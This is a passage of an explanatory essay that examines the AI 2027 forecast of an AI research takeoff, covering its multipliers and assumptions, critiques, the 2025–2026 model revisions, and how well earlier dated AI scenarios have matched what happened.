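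AI 2027 calculates the 19 years for the next step with a formula, but the inputs are guesses. Its quick estimate is that people will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the leading company's median researcher. It guesses that people would need another five years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher, making 15 in total. It then assumes that each equal gain in ability requires multiplying the total research effort by the same factor.

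Going from 10 years of work to 15 multiplies the total by 1.5. The gap to a superintelligent AI researcher is defined as twice as large, so crossing it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice more. That raises the total from 15 years to almost 34, which is another 19 years of work.

The interval is so wide because the formula turns a 25-fold range for a single guess into a range of about 165-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland put an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 25 years around their five-year guess. An input of one year gives 2.3 years for the next step, and an input of 25 years gives about 390, close to the 380 from their simulation.

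For the last step they used the same kind of formula, with a guess at the size of the jump to superintelligence. The upper end of their interval is a million years, which they thought was probably too high, though they could imagine progress slowing dramatically if the company never got more training compute. The overall forecast so gives at least a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100, even if a superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

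### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder by listing ways fast, cheap coding would help. A company could give most of its compute to its most urgent project for a while, run smaller experiments, waste less compute on bugs and test more variables at once. They guessed a range for each effect and subtracted a little because identical copies share blind spots. The combined estimate was 5.8, but they settled on 5 and called it a guess.

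When the AI 2027 forecasters extended the list to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high, and they relied mainly on surveys instead. They mention the 417 result as a reason why 5 may be too high as well.

One estimate began with a company in which everybody works 30 times as fast. Experiments don't run any faster, so each person has only a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their pace to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because they thought research at the leading companies depended more on compute. They extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the compute, and multiplying that by 30 gives an overall speedup of about 7. But their formula should give 26 per cent, which would make the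 speedup nearly 8. The unadjusted poll answer would have given 14, so their adjustment roughly halved the estimate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, a figure they reached by brainstorming, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. The 2.5 came from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root because real companies already employ a mixture. They then applied a discount for lack of diversity, which they called a wild guess, and got 26.

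The other estimate used an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how fast AI would progress if 30 AI copies of each colleague worked 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from compute, then multiplied by the same 2.5 to get 24.

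They were surprised that 26 and 24 were so close, and chose 25. Without the shared factor of 2.5, the two estimates would still agree at about 10 each. But both depend on a few people imagining a workplace that nobody has seen.

The multiplier of 250 is larger than anything the survey respondents could have experienced. The eight friends had attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. For superintelligence they multiplied by another 8, a figure based mostly on judgement. Surveys informed the multipliers for the two AI researchers, but the rest, including all the human-only years, came from argument and judgement. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast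 "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### The arithmetic of one step

In AI 2027's forecast, the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years of human work. If the multiplier stayed at 25, that work would take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. But the AI improves along the way, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from 25 to 250.

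At the start, AI completes a year's worth of human research in about 15 days. Halfway through the 19 years of work, the multiplier is 79 and a human year takes less than five days. By the end it takes a day and a half. Adding up the time for all the work gives

(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years,

or about 3.6 months. The first half of the work takes up about three-quarters of that time.

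This calculation assumes that the multiplier rises with the amount of work done. If it rose with calendar time instead, the step would take about 2.3 months. The published medians of 0.3 years for this step and 0.16 years for the next both fit a multiplier that rises with the amount of work done.

With the same multipliers, this one gap in the takeoff could last anywhere from about two weeks, at the low end of the human-only estimate (2.3 years), to about six years, at the high end (380 years). The forecast leaves a 20 per cent chance that the true figure is outside that range.

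The true uncertainty is wider, because the simulation didn't vary the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based estimate of the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher had a 90 per cent interval of 8 to 139. If the step still requires 19 human-only years and the multiplier still rises tenfold during it, the step takes 11 months with a starting multiplier of 8 and less than three weeks with one of 139.

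Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also estimated how long the first two steps would take. Their medians were 0.55 years for the step from coder to researcher and one year for the step to a superintelligent researcher, so they expected a noticeably slower takeoff. They thought people alone would need 11.5 years for the second step, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland thought they would need 19. Dividing 11.5 years by one year implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 64 in the AI 2027 calculation. Only three forecasters answered, and dividing one median by another is rough, but they seem to have disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about how much AI would speed up research.

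### Whether more AI researchers can replace compute

The main objection to such large multipliers is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. *Takeoff Forecast* imagines 50,000 AI agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. If human researchers were already using all the company's chips, the agents could plan experiments more carefully but couldn't run many more.

A related argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If a tenth of researchers' time goes to something AI can't speed up, research can't become more than ten times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 critique, notes that the human-only estimates add up to well over a century before the multipliers shrink them. Its author later agreed in the comments that the argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. One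 commenter thought a superhuman AI researcher would have to beat people at basically everything except vision, which would leave few slow human tasks to hold it back. Limited compute is a better objection, because it applies however capable the AI researcher is.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers get more from the same chips. Even if half of researchers' time goes to carrying out experiments and AI can't speed that half up, it could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to their survey of eight researchers and the very high pay of top researchers as signs that talent matters a great deal even with fixed compute. They also think AI could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than people at choosing experiments.

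The reply shows that the pace of progress can change even when the number of experiments is fixed, but it is much weaker support for a multiplier of 250. High pay shows that companies value the difference between good and excellent human researchers, but the calculation depends on that advantage continuing to grow far above the human range. In the later AI Futures Model, researchers at about the 99.9th percentile have 3.7 times the research taste of the median. Extending the same curve to nine standard deviations above the median, a level nobody has seen in a researcher, gives nearly 50 times.

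The next table shows the size of the disagreement in months. It keeps the median human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years but assumes the company's chips limit how high the multiplier can rise. The limits are illustrative.

| Highest multiplier | Coder to researcher | To superintelligent researcher | To superintelligence | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 0.9 years |
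| 100 | 4.8 months | 3.9 months | 11.4 months | 1.7 years |
| 25 | 4.8 months | 9.1 months | 45.6 months | 5 years |
| 10 | 5.7 months | 22.8 months | 114 months | 12 years |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 45.6 months | 228 months | 24 years |

Someone can therefore accept all the human-only estimates and the multipliers of 5 and 25, and still expect a five-year takeoff. Most of the extra time falls in the last step, which has the most human work to compress. New chips would raise the ceiling over such a long period, so a real takeoff would probably be shorter than in the lower rows.

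The forecasters are very unsure where a ceiling might be. The AI Futures Model has a 90 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 200 times for the speedup a company could get from unlimited coding labour. Better research taste could add to that speedup, but the interval covers every ceiling in the table.

### Whether ideas become harder to find

Even a company with plenty of chips may run short of easy discoveries. Forecasters represent this with r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of ability takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. The AI is twice as productive by then, so the doubling takes about 0.7 times as long. If r is below 1, the work grows faster than the AI's productivity, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

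The next table shows what this means for a hypothetical AI that takes six months to double its research ability once. In each row, r stays constant until ability has doubled ten times, to about 1,000 times its starting level.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
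| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |

Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and lowered this to 1.2 by April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it at 4. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2025 that most of AI's value would come from wide use in the economy, thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experiment compute. If r started above 1, they expected it to fall soon, limiting the explosion to a less than tenfold gain in software efficiency.

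Much of the gap between Davidson's estimate and the one by Kokotajlo and Lifland comes from how they measure progress. Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this misses abilities the older algorithm could never have reached. As an analogy, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen wouldn't match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities, but they think that is too little.

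This is a reasonable criticism of efficiency measurements, but it doesn't show that r is 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that value from their own guess that people would need five years to get from a median AI researcher to a superhuman one. If they had guessed ten years, r would have been about 2.3, close to Davidson's earlier estimate. Because the value of 4 was derived from their guess about human-only time, it gives no independent support for that guess.

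Davidson's main model, from 2023, covers an earlier part of the process. It divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better software) AI needs to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the assumptions and see which ones affect the result most. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Davidson didn't design the model to predict what happens after full automation, the period that most of their own forecast covers.

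Davidson discussed that later period separately. In 2023 he gave a 65 per cent chance that better software alone would produce accelerating progress, with a median gain of 100 to 1,000 times in effective compute if it did. By April 2025 he gave a 50 per cent chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. He and Tom Houlden then built a model for Forethought that estimates the strength of the feedback loop mainly from trends in efficiency and leaves out growth in the company's compute. Three years of progress in one is far less than the century or more of human-only work that AI 2027 compresses into a year. Part of the difference comes from the units, since normal progress includes extra compute and a growing workforce.

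Even if the feedback loop is too slow for a one-year takeoff, AI could still become very capable fairly soon. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The model assumes that research always needs both labour and compute and that AI never automates all of it, yet it predicts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research by late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035. The model doesn't estimate how long the takeoff will last after AI automates research.

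### A critique of the dates

The best-known technical criticism of AI 2027's forecasts concerns the starting date. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used a separate model to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. The blogger titotal, who also found the error in the expert panel's survey, criticised that model's mathematics, including the shape it assumed for the trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate.

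titotal also showed that the predicted scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks, didn't fit the time-horizon trend used elsewhere in the model. The forecasters accepted this, agreed that they had explained some points badly and promised titotal $500 under a programme that rewards people who find errors. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt that a superhuman coder will arrive in 2027. They don't address takeoff, because the takeoff calculation simply assumes that the superhuman coder exists and starts from there.

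### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It simulates the growth of compute, human labour and AI ability together from the present day, instead of estimating how long humans alone would take to cross each of three gaps. Coding and research taste are separate skills in the model, and experiments use up a limited supply of compute.

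The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the automated coder milestone, meaning it could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researchers. In the third, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder because it requires less efficiency, so a takeoff measured from it will tend to be longer even if events are the same.

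Whether the last stage accelerates depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The forecasters used historical data on how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures to estimate how quickly AI would gain taste. This produced a weaker feedback loop than their April 2025 guesses had. In the AI 2027 calculation, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the one before if taste were the only thing improving, which is close to the bottom row of the table for r.

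Takeoff in the new model is faster than that row suggests because the model also includes growing compute and further improvement in coding. With Lifland's settings, AI takes a median of about five years to go from automated coder to superintelligence, but it takes less than a year in 26 per cent of simulations and less than three years in 43 per cent. When takeoff is measured from the superhuman coder, as in AI 2027, it has a 38 per cent chance of being at least as fast as the old median. The forecasters' earlier central estimate therefore falls in the faster part of their new range.

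Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff than the model produced. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within one year to 30 per cent and within three years to 60 per cent, because he thought AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out, and that companies would switch to research that needs less compute. These adjustments cut Lifland's median takeoff by more than half, to about two years. Kokotajlo's median was about one and a half years. He trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates. He expected little new evidence about takeoff over the following year and thought arguments about how to model it mattered more.

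The dates changed for mostly different reasons. With median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the most comparable version of the old one. About two of those years came from expecting AI to help less with research before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and revised settings each added about another year. Part of the change corrected a bug in how the old timelines model calculated AI's help with research before the superhuman coder. That bug affected the starting date, not the 2025 takeoff calculation above.

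Some changes to the model affect both when the takeoff starts and how fast it goes. When one user changed a setting so that coding automation came later, the takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers delayed the automated coder to about 2040 in two different ways, and both times the takeoff lasted about four years and two months. He thought it was slower mainly because compute is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right. He suspects that a later takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated so much compute before it began.

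### The updates of 2026

In April 2026, the forecasters published earlier dates but barely changed their views on takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months at a constant rate, that reduction alone makes the date about six months earlier.

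Their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because the start of takeoff and this later milestone moved by similar amounts, the interval between them hardly changed. The only adjustment to takeoff itself was a minor change to Kokotajlo's settings that made his takeoff slightly faster.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again, but the takeoff in its model became somewhat slower. The forecasters added two ways to predict when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times, and that the excess over the normal speed was doubling every five months. That excess would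 have to grow from 1 to 19 times the normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. The methods based on time horizons and revenue gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing the settings.

The takeoff became slower because the forecasters noticed, while working on AI 2040, that a better algorithm has little effect on a company's AI until the company has used it in training. Earlier versions of the model left out this delay, so they produced very fast takeoffs too easily. If every new generation needed at least a month of training, for example, ten generations would take at least ten months however quickly AI found the improvements. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI gains research taste after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation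 by P-Zero Research, which pushes the forecast toward a faster takeoff.

| Forecast | Change in the date of automated coding | Change in takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Slower at the median, with a 38% chance of matching the old median |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | Almost none, slightly faster for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Somewhat slower in the model |

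Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no pause or government intervention. A player who negotiates a treaty in the tabletop exercise is therefore changing something the forecasts don't cover.

Judgement still has a large effect on the final numbers. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for the August update, thought the model's slowest takeoffs were too slow because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production. For each simulation, he randomly either capped the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. He also thought real research might contain delays that the model misses, so he gave each simulation a 25 per cent chance of a six-month minimum. He had sensible reasons for both adjustments, but he chose the two-year, five-year and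 six-month limits himself, and they directly determine how much of his forecast falls at either end.

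## How dated scenarios compare with what happened

Nobody can check the multipliers behind the one-year takeoff until AI takes over AI research. But takeoff scenarios also give dates and numbers for earlier years, and readers have compared some of these with what happened. The longest such record is for an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026, much as his team later wrote AI 2027. He wrote it for a workshop on such stories and aimed for the most realistic detailed future he could manage. He planned to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but posted the first five years to get feedback before writing more. People have graded those five years, which contain no takeoff.

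### What the 2021 essay got right and wrong

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's essay with him and found it alarmingly accurate. Kokotajlo had expected AI companies to earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs, which he put at more than $100 million. For 2025, he predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several AIs call on one another and check the results. Developers now build such systems, which they call agent frameworks. He also expected the AI assistant to arrive in 2026. Kokotajlo says he mostly asked what the obvious next use of existing technology was, and was rather lucky with the exact years.

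His largest miss was the political prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet by 2026, with different ideological groups using entirely separate technology. He also thought developers would turn language models into agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Developers instead used mathematics, coding and web research.

Some of his errors were about pace. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post written to launch the later scenario, gives the true dates for the first two rows below, and Collier's interview gives the other two.

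| Event | In the essay | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| Regular chatbot users in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Billions, according to Kokotajlo |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |

Kokotajlo thinks the Diplomacy result was partly a cheat, because the AI did well only against people who didn't know they were playing an AI. Still, software and its use mostly came sooner than he expected, and chip factories came later.

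The error about factories matters for takeoff forecasts because Lifland and Halstead both shorten theirs to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how quickly companies could build factories and how much AI would help. He denies that he overestimates physical change in general, since the essay predicted neither self-driving cars nor any economic growth from AI by 2026.

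### An outside count

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider listed 35 predictions the scenario made for 2022 to 2024 and scored each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The work took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick search where the grader was unsure. The published totals contain an adding error, so the bottom row here is the sum of the rows above it.

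| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

This is a good result for an essay that offered one possible history rather than a list of predictions. The grader thought it got the overall pace about right, slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do, and did better on technology than on society. But the share of correct predictions fell by almost half in two years. Each year in the story depends on the one before, so errors accumulate, and all of them can affect a takeoff at the end of a scenario.

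The grades also depend on who gives them. The essay predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The outside grader counted this among the essay's most impressive successes, but Collier listed it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The outside grading wasn't completely independent, because the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who didn't check all of them carefully.

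### Remembering the winner

People remember the essay because it turned out well. Suppose 20 people each write a detailed history of the next five years, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is 64 per cent. Someone who hears only about the most successful forecast can't tell whether the person who wrote it was skilled or lucky.

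*2025 in AI predictions* includes three forecasts that proved wrong or mostly wrong. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, by which he meant a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. Kokotajlo told Collier that a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now, but he thinks far more people made the opposite mistake and dismissed it as science fiction.

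AI 2027 provides a fairer test, because it had a large audience before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They accepted that any particular version of events might be unlikely, so when they grade the scenario themselves, they focus on how fast reality is moving compared with the story.

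### How a pace score works

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gave a pace score to each of 15 numerical predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 100 per cent means events are on schedule, and 50 per cent means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace. The published score was 44 per cent.

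OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

The same data on time horizons can make AI 2027 look too fast or about right, depending on which version of its forecast a grader uses. The length of coding task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph originally published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the underlying model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, it was growing at 104 per cent of the predicted pace.

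Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent, summarised as roughly 65 per cent. Averaging the 15 scores would have given 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged 53 per cent. Their choice seems right, because they were mainly unsure what a given amount of compute would enable AI to do, which they could measure more directly.

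### From 65 per cent to 75

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent in his own forecast. At that pace, they calculate, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The rise from 65 to 75 per cent partly reflects events. By spring 2026, the valuations of AI companies had caught up with the scenario, which had the leading company worth $1 trillion in April, and revenue had moved further ahead of it. But the forecasters also dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures, so dropping those predictions probably raised the result. A plain average of the individual scores had also already given 75 per cent in February. The rise is therefore weak evidence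 that AI progress sped up in 2026.

Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60 per cent would put the arrival of the automated coder in early 2028, and found it interesting that his three other forecasting methods gave similar dates. But the group's own range is 70 to 90 per cent, which would put the arrival between about February and September 2027, earlier than his other methods suggested.

The most disputed score was for AI's contribution to AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this "uplift" had scored only 17 per cent in February, and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift was growing about as fast as expected but from a lower starting level, which the team had overestimated when they wrote AI 2027.

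A simple example shows that he could be right. Suppose the scenario starts with research going 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI, and this uplift grows by 0.03 a month. In reality, uplift starts at 1 and grows by the same 0.03 a month. After ten months it has reached 1.30, a level the scenario reached in less than two months, so the pace score is 17 per cent even though uplift is growing at exactly the predicted rate. Six months later the score would be 48 per cent, with uplift still growing at that rate. A pace score can therefore rise just because an early mistake matters less over time.

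The starting point still matters, because if AI was helping less in 2025 than the forecasters believed, it has further to go before it can drive a takeoff.

### Who else has checked

The same people wrote AI 2027 and most of its grades. They published their scoring in a spreadsheet and reported several results that count against them, but they had to decide what counted as success for predictions without numbers. For example, the scenario predicted that developers would frequently update their models instead of finishing one and starting another. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this had come true. One reader objected that AI 2027 never defined "frequently" and that he had pictured models learning from the news every day or week.

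*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check made that autumn, found progress about one month behind the scenario, which had been published six months earlier. That implies a pace of about 83 per cent of the scenario's. The scenario's writers put it lower the following February, at 65 per cent, so they don't appear to have graded themselves generously overall.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight major predictions from another dated forecast, an essay that expected AGI by 2027. After two years, the grader judged three to be on track and one clearly wrong, and left four undecided. The grader also published in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which would be a useful addition to AI 2027's grading.

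### AI 2027's account of 2026

Lifland and colleagues think the scenario's section on early 2026, which covers the automation of coding, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government starts taking AGI seriously, merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority, was less accurate. Lifland and colleagues think they would probably have heard if this had happened.

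The story also had the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Measurements using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, roughly support this. The forecasters' blog gives a gap of about seven months. The forum copy of the same update gives four, but adds that this is probably too short because it would mean China already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

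Security was behind the scenario's schedule. By this point in the story, the leading company is well protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic are that secure, because neither is secure against today's AI agents. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they believe attention has risen and that they may have picked a poor measure.

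The scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. A company that is six months ahead could stop for a few months to work on safety and still be in front, but one with a one-month lead would need its rivals to stop as well. Players in games and crisis exercises that start from the scenario's larger lead may therefore find it too easy to slow down.

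For the end of 2026, AI 2027 has AI research going 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and the leading company earning $55 billion a year. The corresponding time horizon, the length of coding task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, depends on the model used. It is about three working weeks in a typical run at AI 2027's speed in the model published with the scenario, and about a year in a run at the same speed in the forecasters' newer model. A measured horizon of three months in December would therefore be well ahead of AI 2027 by the old model and well behind it by the new one. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of the year it would be hard to say with confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

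### Forecasts that were too slow

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but other forecasts, some for the same year, predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasters in a survey about AI progress in 2025 overestimated the SWE-bench score for December, expecting 88 per cent when the actual score was 81 per cent. But they expected only about half the revenue that the leading companies went on to earn.

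These errors are hard to turn into a forecast of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI still lacks can expect both high scores and a late AGI, so a disappointing benchmark result gives them little reason to change their date.

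Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, was too slow because it underestimated progress in algorithms. In a retrospective quoted in the discussion of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when they improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, 30 per cent a year compounds to a gain of less than 4 times, and 200 per cent to a gain of 243 times. Cotra had relied mainly on a single paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

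The AI 2027 takeoff calculation could contain the same kind of mistake, because it also depends on a few numbers that are largely guesses. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she was least sure of, so admitting that a number is weak doesn't stop it from deciding the result. The Bio Anchors error made the forecast too slow, but a similar error in a takeoff calculation could make it either too slow or too fast.

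### Why these grades don't test takeoff

Lifland and Kokotajlo applied their 65 per cent figure to the takeoff in AI 2027 as well as to the events before it. In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The later start is based on comparing the scenario with real events. But the division also stretches the takeoff from 12 months to more than 18, and that longer duration has not been tested against real events.

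A longer wait before takeoff doesn't necessarily mean a longer takeoff. Human researchers and growing supplies of compute produce most of the progress before takeoff, while AI researchers are supposed to produce most of it during takeoff. Slow sales or a disappointing coding score in 2025 could therefore delay the start without changing how strongly AI speeds up its own development afterwards. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though Kokotajlo still expected a faster one.

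In the takeoff calculation, takeoff would last about five years instead of one if a shortage of chips stopped the progress multiplier from rising above 25. But the multiplier doesn't reach 25 until AI matches the best human researchers, so 2025 and 2026 would look the same either way, and AI 2027 would get the same grades for those years.

One reader of Second Thoughts made a similar complaint, that AI 2027 is two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous jump after that. The first could come true without the second. The newsletter itself argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a more complicated future make fairly similar predictions for the period before very capable AI exists. Lifland thought there would be evidence before then, but that it would be hard to interpret and many people might miss it.

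The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay doesn't close this gap, as he partly recognises. He told Collier that AI 2027 is easier to get right in one respect, because it covers fewer years. But the 2021 essay described the change from models that predict text to working agents, while AI 2027 adds large organisations of AIs, models that keep learning, new designs and an intelligence explosion. He thinks readers should give his record some, but not unlimited, weight in judging the new scenario.

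### Measuring AI's help with AI research

The most relevant evidence before takeoff is how much AI already speeds up AI research, because takeoff forecasts depend on that speedup growing. Researchers have measured or estimated it for several kinds of work. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with early-2025 AI tools and others without. A later METR study found a small speedup. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, and Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives an outside estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic.

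| Source | What it covers | Speed with AI, where 1 is no change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Open-source programming, early-2025 tools | Below 1 |
| Later METR study | Programming | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic survey, autumn 2025 | Own coding, among heavy users of its tools | 1.25 |
| Redwood Research, start of 2026 | Research engineering | About 1.4 |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 1.6 |
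| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | Own coding | 4 |

METR's randomised trial has the strongest design of these studies, but it covers tools that are now old and programmers outside the AI companies. METR thinks the later study understates the benefit of AI, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Anthropic surveys cover the right people but rely on their impressions. METR's trial is a reason to distrust such impressions, since its participants worked more slowly when they could use AI.

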